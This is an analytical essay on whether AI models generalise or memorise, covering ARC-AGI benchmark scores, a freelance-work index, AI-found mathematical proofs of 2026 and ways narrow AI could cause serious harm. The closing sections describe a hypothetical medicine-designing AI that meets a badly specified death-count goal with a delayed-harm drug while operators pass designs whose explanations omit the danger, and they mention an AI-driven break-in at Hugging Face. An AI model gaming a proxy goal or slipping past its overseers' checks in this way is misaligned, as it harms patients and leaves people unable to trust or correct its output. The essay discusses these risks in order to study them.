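In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Put simply, each task that a system masters counts towards its intelligence in proportion to

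generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system's training already covered. A lookup table that contains the answers scores zero, because it doesn't have to generalise at all. If a person learns a card game in ten minutes and a program needs a million practice games to play equally well, the person is the more intelligent of the two at that task. This definition is close to what Yudkowsky meant by generality in 2021.

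With the paper, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids and then a new input, and the solver has to find the rule and produce the matching output. The tasks need only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and symmetry. In the following puzzle, invented here as a small example, each digit stands for a colour and 0 is the background:

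```
Example 1: input     Example 1: output
3 0 0 0 0            0 0 0 0 0
0 2 2 2 0            0 2 2 2 0
0 2 0 2 0            0 2 3 2 0
0 2 2 2 0            0 2 2 2 0
0 0 0 0 0            0 0 0 0 0

Example 2: input     Example 2: output
0 0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0          0 1 1 1 1 0
0 1 0 0 1 0          0 1 4 4 1 0
0 1 1 1 1 0          0 1 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0 4          0 0 0 0 0 0

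New input
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 6 6 6 6 0
0 6 0 0 6 0
0 6 0 0 6 0
0 6 6 6 6 0
8 0 0 0 0 0
```

One rule that fits both examples is to fill the hole with the loose cell's colour and then erase the loose cell. Moving the loose cell into the hole would fit the first example but not the second, where one loose cell becomes two. Under the rule that fits both, the four cells in the middle of the new grid become 8 and the 8 in the corner becomes 0.

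A model can't solve an unpublished puzzle by recalling its answer. But if it has practised on thousands of puzzles about filling holes, it only has to recognise which familiar rule applies. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how developers can produce such practice. A model invents puzzles, solves them and checks the solutions, and developers train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could cover most of the kinds of puzzle in a hidden test set without the model seeing any of the test puzzles.

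The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta, though the prompt gave only numbers and did not mention ARC. A hidden test set therefore prevents models from recalling answers, but they can still recall methods unless its tasks also differ in kind from the public ones.

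### Scores on the three versions

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The Foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve every task. This doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all.

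ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human baseline. A perfect score requires completing every level in no more actions than that baseline.

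The table draws on the Foundation's paper, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026); a December 2025 analysis by ARC Prize; ARC Prize's *Results*; Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*; and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Where there are two scores for ARC-AGI-3, the first is from ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second is from a set-up that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

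| Version | Date | System | Score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Contest winner | 53.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 per task |
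| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%; 99.9% | $26,098; $18,817 for the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%; 100% | – |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard set-up, 81.2%. As a rough cost comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

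Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model with 176 billion parameters. On ARC-AGI-3, its agents tried short series of actions and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the ideas they had ruled out, without any training on the test games. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many complementary choices rather than one decisive trick. A much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and no pretraining, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A system can therefore solve about a third of those puzzles and still be useless for most other tasks, so a score is limited evidence of generality.

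### How models learned the games

The models that scored below 1% in the spring could often tell what a single action did. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts and found that models combined these correct observations into a false picture of the whole game. They also abandoned correct ideas and kept wrong ones. One would expect these results from a system with many shallow patterns and no good way to build a world model from them.

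Part of the problem was the test set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues used software that made Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happened, and plan with it. The two models together scored about 99% on the public games with no change to their parameters. The earlier failures were therefore poor evidence that the models could not work out such rules.

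GPT-6 Astra did something similar with less help. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the objects, their positions and the planned moves. When researchers also let it run code, it built specialised tools. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program for finding paths, another for fighting and a third for predicting the guards' patrols, then checked its predictions against the game.

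A system that only recalled stored answers would have failed almost every hidden game, because each game had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The designers rejected two games as too alike if one program could solve both in less than half the combined length of two separate programs. Cunningham's theory lacks this kind of similarity measure, although the designers' measure compares the games with one another and not with the training data. Outsiders can't rule out that developers trained their models on many invented games. But the skill of finding out how a game works is mainly what carries over from one such game to another, and someone who calls this recall no longer holds the strong claim that models only memorise.

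### What Chollet concluded

Chollet's view of language models has changed as their scores have risen. The Foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3, which lists him as benchmark designer, holds that models without written reasoning can only memorise patterns and interpolate between them. It credits reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, with some real ability to adapt to new tasks. But it argues that they reason well only in domains that their training covers and where their answers can be checked exactly. Human reasoning, it says, is not tied to knowledge in this way. According to The Decoder, Chollet argued at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a true AGI would eventually solve it because ordinary people can.

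By September, GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it, out of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. In a post that Chollet reviewed, it called the result a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not AGI because the games are small, have fixed rules and clear goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

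Chollet's own definition gives a better reason, because it includes everything the player brings to the test, while action counts measure only the experience gained during it. A model trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime may need half as many moves as a person and still be the less efficient learner. People also start with a lot, from evolution and years of handling objects and playing games, and nobody has a convincing way to measure that on the same scale as a model's training.

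The Foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones, and plans to launch it in early 2027. Critics could object that a test that changes after every success can never confirm AGI. The Foundation accepts that its target, the remaining gap between AI and people, keeps moving. With each version, it has still made a definite prediction about what AI would find hard, and the best models have now surpassed all three.

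### Real freelance work

Games and puzzles are narrow by design. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests breadth by giving AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

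If agents could only recall stored work, they should succeed only on projects that closely match published examples, and a client's instructions and files are usually particular to the job. Their success rate should also rise no faster than developers can collect similar examples, which makes a 16-fold rise in 13 months difficult to explain. The weak claim, that models memorise too much and infer too little, fits the figures more easily, because developers may have trained agents on much more work of this kind and even the best agent still fails on most projects.

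GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but did acceptable freelance work only about a fifth of the time. Learning a small game quickly therefore doesn't guarantee competence across many kinds of work. A game responds to every move and ends when the player wins, but a freelancer often has no such feedback when judging whether a design or video is good enough.

### Testing an unfamiliar kind of mind

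Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" with mechanisms unlike human ones. She therefore recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, which, like AI, can't explain how they reach an answer.

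Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Psychologists found that he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been reacting to small movements that people made without noticing when he reached the right number. They discovered this by removing one possible source of help at a time, and more sums of the same kind would never have revealed it. Altered tasks and hidden test sets are meant to remove such help when testing language models.

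Mitchell's argument matters most when someone uses a test score to predict performance on other tasks. A person who passes a law exam can usually do much of a lawyer's other work, because people tend to acquire these abilities together. A model may pass for different reasons, so predicting its other abilities from the exam requires separate evidence. The argument is a weaker reason to doubt what models have already done, because a freelance project completed by an agent is complete whatever mechanism the agent used.

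### Rediscovering general relativity

No model can have stored a new theorem, or an old discovery if its training data ends before the discovery was made. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal described the proposal in October 2026.

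Most of the ingredients of general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's laws could explain. A model would have to combine these into equations connecting matter with the curvature of space and time. Mercury's orbit would then provide an exact check on the result.

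The main practical difficulty is the shortage of old text. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues have trained a series of models, called Ranke-4B, entirely on historical text, which ends in 1913 for the earliest version. Each model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the 15 trillion that a large modern model might use. A model that small would probably fail to derive general relativity even if the same design could do so with more data. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to derive it, so passing the test requires much more than ordinary human intelligence.

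Success would be much more informative, as long as the model had no help. Researchers who know the answer could easily give it away through their choice of questions, or by picking the one promising attempt out of thousands. Later knowledge could also get into the training data, because many old books exist in digital form only as later editions with modern introductions and notes.

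## What AI's mathematical discoveries show

AI models settled hundreds of open problems in the second half of 2026. Settling an open problem requires an argument that nobody has written down, so these models can't have recalled the answers. This refutes the strong claim that they only memorise.

Some of the answers also contradicted what experts believed. In 2007 Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could quickly perform any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult the right list of yes-or-no answers. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that it could. Most specialists had expected the opposite, as Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), so a system that only repeated the literature would have answered no.

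But a new theorem doesn't need new techniques. Every step of a proof may be familiar, and only the combination new. Even a calculator gives new answers without having ideas. How much a theorem shows about the AI that proved it therefore depends on which parts of the proof already existed and how hard it was to see that they fitted together.

Mathematicians recombine old techniques too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recalls the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. One of his own is to replace a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He found this trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less alike. He still called the solutions "deeply creative". The technique was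 already in the literature, but the model had to find that it applied to two such different problems.

### The results of 2026

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 6 October it released 722 papers on another 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the wave of AI results as unprecedented in the history of science.

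The most famous of the solved problems was the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. One form states that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by at most about √n, ignoring smaller factors. For n = 10⁴⁰ there are about 10³⁸ primes, and the estimate is off by at most about 10²⁰. In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker version with n^(7/8) in place of √n, which allows an error of about 10³⁵. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

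Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger grids have many more terms, but there are quick ways to compute the determinant. The new theorem rules out a comparably quick way to compute the permanent. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n grid must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0. Since n^k = exp(k log n), this eventually exceeds every power of n.

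Mathematicians have examined where the ideas came from in only a few cases. Two of the best documented concern the Riemann hypothesis and a result about fluids.

### A fluid that blows up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. A famous problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed grows without limit, in a finite time. In September OpenAI's model proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The case without a force remained open.

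A day earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a similar result, found with Alpöge, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of misconduct, and the two sides' accounts differ. But Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that they agree that both results built on recent work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. This attribution is probably right, because OpenAI had little to gain by conceding it during a dispute about credit.

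Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already made fluids blow up, but with forces that were not smooth and with either no viscosity or a weakened form of it. OpenAI's solution did so with a smooth force and full viscosity. It took 166 pages and at least about $15 million of computing. In mid-September Aaronson thought that probably no human had yet read and understood it, so it was too early to say whether the extension needed a new idea or a lot of careful work with the old one. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

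The mathematician Nestor Guillen thinks the credit given to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supports his view of language models. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, he adopts an idea from Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues. They see large models as a cultural technology, something like a library, that lets people use what others have worked out, rather than mainly as intelligent agents. On this view, a proof by a model is a reason for mathematicians to be proud of what they have built together.

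The fluid result fits Guillen's view, but almost any theorem would. Buckmaster relied on the same two predecessors, and nobody concludes from this that he only retrieves other people's work. Deciding whether the model is a cultural technology or a mathematician would require knowing how far it went beyond its sources, which nobody yet knows in this case.

### From Stepanov to the Riemann hypothesis

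Most of what is known about the origins of the Riemann proof comes from Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge took part in the work and works for Anthropic, but he names the proof's ingredients precisely enough for other specialists to check.

He describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument proves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers, and works roughly like this:

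1. The aim is to show that an equation has at most a certain number of solutions, N.
2. Stepanov constructed a function that is zero at every solution, and m times over at each one. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. The number m is called the multiplicity.
3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, and a similar limit applies to Stepanov's function. So N × m ≤ D, which gives N ≤ D/m.
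4. If he could raise m without raising D as fast, the limit on N became tighter.

The standard test for a repeated zero is to differentiate, because (x − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at 2. Whole numbers can't be differentiated in this way, so the argument had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

According to Alpöge, two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy" problem, at least one of them new, led to the way round this obstacle. He steered the work to a setting where the same tricks might apply to the real problem. There, he and Claude considered using theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Applying many lifts in a row would imitate multiplicity, with each lift standing in for one repeat. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested using √X lifts, which is 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge described this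 suggestion as the one line that would astonish other mathematicians.

Stepanov's strategy and the theta lifts were therefore known. Using a long chain of lifts as a substitute for multiplicity was new, as was an idea in the toy problem. AI had also done some of the groundwork very recently. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result on "Stepanov determinants" that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and ends with the proof on 16 November.

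Claude had no finished proof to copy. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that attempts to prove the same hypothesis. The draft takes a different approach, and Masullo says it is far from ready.

The Riemann proof is better evidence of invention than the fluid result. Mathematicians had known for decades that Stepanov's argument worked for function fields, and many wanted to transfer it to ordinary primes, so knowing the argument was evidently not enough to find the proof. But Alpöge chose the toy problem and found the setting that matched it, so this part of the invention was at least partly human.

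### What people, search and proof checkers contributed

The amount of human help varied greatly:

| Result | People's part | Reported computing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (OpenAI, September) | A published approach; the two sides dispute the rest | At least about $15 million | Lean |
| 372 open problems (OpenAI, October) | Usually a single prompt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | Lean for 42% |
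| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Months of expert guidance | – | Lean, with several separate checkers |
| Minimum spanning trees (Khanna and colleagues, November) | Very little until the proof existed, then checking and simplifying it | – | The researchers' own reading |

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis was an exception, and presumably took far more computing. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each solved problem cost about $1,100 to $11,000 in total. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems.

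Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Alpöge released the Riemann proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that versions in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, describes a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean, and places this proof at the Lean-only end.

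*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks that volunteers completed within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement was the real Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already written into Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. When the proof appeared, Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several results without one had failed. OpenAI has withdrawn three of its October proofs.

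A certificate shows that a theorem is true, but not how a model found the proof or whether the proof contains an idea that would be useful elsewhere. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from the Riemann proof.

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

In August, many of AI's best-known results were counterexamples, which disprove a general statement by producing one case where it fails. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, considered why in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He noted that models could also prove difficult statements, but that almost all of the most famous problems they had solved were settled by counterexamples.

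If this had remained true, it would have supported the view that AI works mainly by memory and search. A system can look for a counterexample by proposing thousands of candidates and testing each one, but it can't prove a statement about infinitely many cases by testing them one at a time.

Gowers warned that "counterexample" is harder to define than it looks. His example was Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that there is a number N above which every odd number is the sum of three primes. No mathematician would call this theorem a counterexample, because all the difficulty lies in proving something about every odd number above N. Formally, though, someone could say that Vinogradov refuted the claim "no such N exists" by finding an example. Anyone counting counterexamples therefore has to decide which part of each statement was the hard part.

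Leech and colleagues later classed only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) as counterexamples and most as general proofs, which doesn't support the early impression that AI models were better at counterexamples. However, their count covers only one release from one company. The models of early 2026 may also have been better at counterexamples, with later models catching up on proofs.

This weakens one argument for the memory-and-search view but does not refute the view, because a system with a proof checker can also search for proofs.

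### Broad memory and long search

The hypothetical mathematician Yudkowsky described in 2021 would make up for shallow thinking with an enormous memory and a very deep search. There is good evidence that AI's discoveries draw on such a memory. Torres cites a Quanta article in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann proof uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Few people could know all of that well enough to use it. A system that has read everything is also more likely to try Sauer's trick on a problem where no specialist would have thought of it.

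But a large memory is useful only if the system can find the right item in it. The wording of Sauer's two problems didn't point to his trick, or specialists would have noticed. The model needed a measure of similarity that reflected the structure of the problems, and stored examples alone don't supply one.

The October results are difficult to explain by search alone. Suppose a proof requires 50 choices, each with ten plausible options. That gives 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, while a budget of 20 million tokens allows only a few thousand attempts of several thousand tokens each. A checker can rule out some sequences early by rejecting false steps, but it can't reject steps that are true and lead nowhere. Success must therefore depend mostly on choosing good steps to try.

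That doesn't show where the good choices come from. The chess network that learned from Stockfish plays at grandmaster level without searching, because its training compressed the results of billions of earlier searches. Reinforcement learning on millions of mathematical problems could have done the same for proofs. A model that finds a proof in three hours might be relying on a much longer search done during training. OpenAI has not published how it trained the model, so outsiders can't estimate how much the model relies on such a search.

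### New concepts

A different reading is that the models have learned real mathematical abstractions. The best evidence is a construction that nobody had seen before, in a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October. The conjecture concerns how well computers can approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems, and implies that for many of them the known methods can't be improved unless P = NP. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for many years. She told him that OpenAI's proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information so that errors can be detected. It was neither of the codes that specialists normally use, and she described it as alien.

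Both companies' proofs of VP ≠ VNP also avoid the obvious route, Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme researchers had spent years developing to attack this question. A system that followed the bulk of the literature would have used it. Aaronson, who had not yet studied the proofs closely, saw a difficult new step that compresses the computation so that diagonalisation, one of the oldest methods in the field, can be applied.

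Something can be new without being a good abstraction. Mathematicians value concepts that shorten many later arguments. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says one of his own best theorems is very easy to prove once the preliminary definitions are right. Moshkovitz suspects that the Unique Games Conjecture may also have a proof based on a more natural code. By this standard, 17 million lines of Lean look more like an enormous amount of correct work than deep understanding. Alpöge expects drastic simplifications, perhaps very soon. If a model produced them, that would be better evidence of abstraction than the original proof.

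There are early signs that the results build on one another. At least four other papers in the October release cite the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and the solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other results from the release. Within six weeks, Alpöge and Claude had built on OpenAI's determinant result to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. Using someone's theorem is easier than adopting their way of thinking, but progress this fast would be surprising if each proof were an isolated trick.

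### Fields where answers can be checked

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded to the October release in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the procedure, the system's design, its training or its failure rate. He wrote that the release could be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers can be checked, "with no generality whatsoever".

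The failure rate is now known to have been about 91%, with most successes coming from one prompt. But the design and training remain undisclosed, so Marcus is right that the release itself provides little evidence about other fields.

But his second possibility is too strong for at least one model. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with minimal human help. The same general-purpose model completed the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so its abilities are not confined to mathematics.

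Games also give clear feedback, so a milder version of Marcus's suspicion could still be right. Yudkowsky holds a similar view. In a November comment quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He also argued that the Riemann hypothesis differed from earlier successes because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. Critics could say of other famous problems that AI had solved only the ones that happened to suit it.

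More theorems can't test this reading, because they all come from fields with reliable checks. The parts of mathematics without such checks are more informative. No proof checker can determine whether a question is worth asking or a definition will prove useful. People wrote the 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model attempted, and Alpöge chose the toy problem that led to the Riemann proof. When models designed tests of AI systems for METR, its staff found a similar weakness in the tests. Of the three readings, the one in which skill depends on checking fits the present evidence best, but it is compatible with either of the others, because a model could learn shallow tricks or deep abstractions from the same checker.

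### The abc conjecture

Yudkowsky's example of what a shallow mind might prove was the abc conjecture. Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) reported on 8 December that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a solution found with Claude, along with solutions to other important problems. He had shared 41 files prepared with Lean but had not yet published the proofs. A day later, Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish mathematician claims AI breakthrough on decades-old problem* reported that independent verification was still to come. Unlike the Riemann proof, the claimed solution had therefore not yet been publicly checked.

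A complete, checked proof would fit what Yudkowsky said in 2021 and Ngo's view equally well. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical, a mind could find such a proof without deep abstraction, but a system whose stored patterns had turned into abstractions could also find one. The hypothetical mind learned its patterns of proof through self-play, whereas Claude learned from human mathematics first and worked with an expert.

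Other evidence could separate the two views:

- Researchers could trace what happens inside a model when it applies one idea in two distant fields. If the same internal features were active in both, and suppressing them spoiled both proofs, the model would be using a shared abstraction. Separate features for each field would suggest a collection of local tricks.
- They could train a model without any text on one branch of mathematics, then give it a textbook and count how many exercises it needed to become competent. A number close to a good student's would support Ngo. A number thousands of times larger would support the view that the model's skill depends on having stored a great many patterns.
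- They could give a model a long proof of its own and ask for concepts that make it short, then test whether those concepts also shorten proofs of theorems it had not seen.
- They could set it scientific problems where experiments are slow and simulations too costly to repeat endlessly, such as Yudkowsky's example of nanotechnology.

The first three tests require access to the model or its training, and only the developers of the systems that produced the 2026 proofs have that access.

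## How AI could do serious harm without being general

An attack on a hospital's computers does the same damage whether the AI that planned it relied on deep abstractions or shallow tricks. People can therefore ask how dangerous AI is without settling how deeply it thinks. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that even those who doubt AGI is coming should worry, because much less capable AI could cause a disaster. People tend to dismiss the gravest risks of AI along with AGI, because few agree on what AGI means and many think it is far off.

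### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. To do serious harm in a dangerous field, an AI needs skill in that field and little skill in others.
2. An AI can be very good in one field and poor in most others.
3. The AI, or a person who uses its output, has access to the people or systems at risk.
4. Either a person wants to do harm, or someone has given the AI a badly specified goal that a harmful action would achieve.

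If all four hold, serious harm can happen without AGI.

The chess program Stockfish plays better than any person but can do nothing else. Language models are broader, but they too have improved unevenly. Transformer therefore expects the first dangers to whole societies to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

The claim that harm needs skill in only one field is less secure. To extort money from a hospital, a criminal may have to find a flaw in its software, trick an employee, negotiate a ransom and hide the proceeds. Transformer's main example is a malicious expert who uses a model with strong biological abilities to create a new biological weapon. The expert supplies the general ability that the AI lacks by planning, doing the laboratory work and deciding what to do when something goes wrong. The danger is still real, because some people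 do want to cause harm, but it depends on how many of them can do the parts that the AI can't.

### A medicine that lowers the number of deaths

An older thought experiment suggests that even if nobody intends harm, innocent people might fill the gaps in an AI's abilities that a malicious expert would otherwise fill. In the experiment, engineers build an AI that only designs medicines and give it the goal of minimising the number of deaths fifty years from now.

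In a population of 8 billion with a death rate of 0.8% a year, 64 million people die each year. Better medicine would lower that number, but so would a smaller population. If the population halved over fifty years and the death rate stayed the same, 32 million people would die each year. A drug that passed its safety trials and caused harm years later could therefore score better on this measure than a cure for cancer. The AI would not need to understand politics or want power, because regulators, manufacturers and doctors would unwittingly approve, make and prescribe the drug.

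Critics of the example objected that competent engineers would choose a better measure, such as the risk of death for people alive now. Such engineers would probably avoid this mistake, but other measures can fail too. For instance, the death rate in year fifty would fall if the frailest people had already died.

Another objection was that a system with no model of human minds couldn't lie, so its operators could ask it what each drug would do. But any explanation of a complicated drug leaves something out. If the operators keep rejecting designs whose explanations alarm them, they may end up choosing a design whose explanation happens to omit the alarming part.

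The example shows that a narrow system could be deadly in principle, but it is weak evidence that this is likely. Every check would have to fail for years, and the AI would have to predict a drug's delayed effects far better than anyone can now. More realistic cases involve fields where AI is already strong and its output takes effect immediately.

### Attacks on computers

Computer attacks satisfy the four premises better than anything else. Software is one of AI's strongest fields, and an attacker can reach millions of targets over the internet and needs no laboratory. In June 2026, intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of AI-powered attacks on advanced systems, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*).

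In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning in an open letter. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they expected hospitals, water treatment plants and other vital services to face many threats as AI made advanced attacks cheaper. A few days later, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the level of cybersecurity risk it calls "critical". Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company would initially let only trusted testers use the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities.

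The letter and the agencies' statement are forecasts, not records of attacks. Many of the companies that signed the letter sell AI or security products, so they have a commercial reason to stress the urgency. OpenAI's restriction is better evidence because it limits what the company can sell. The clearest recorded case of a serious AI attack is the break-in at Hugging Face in July, which no criminal ordered.

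### Weaknesses in cryptography

In cryptography, a mathematical discovery can do damage directly. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. For example, multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two factors from 3,233 takes longer. For numbers hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can find the factors in a reasonable time by any published method. A faster method for such a problem would be pure mathematics, but it could expose private messages and bank transfers.

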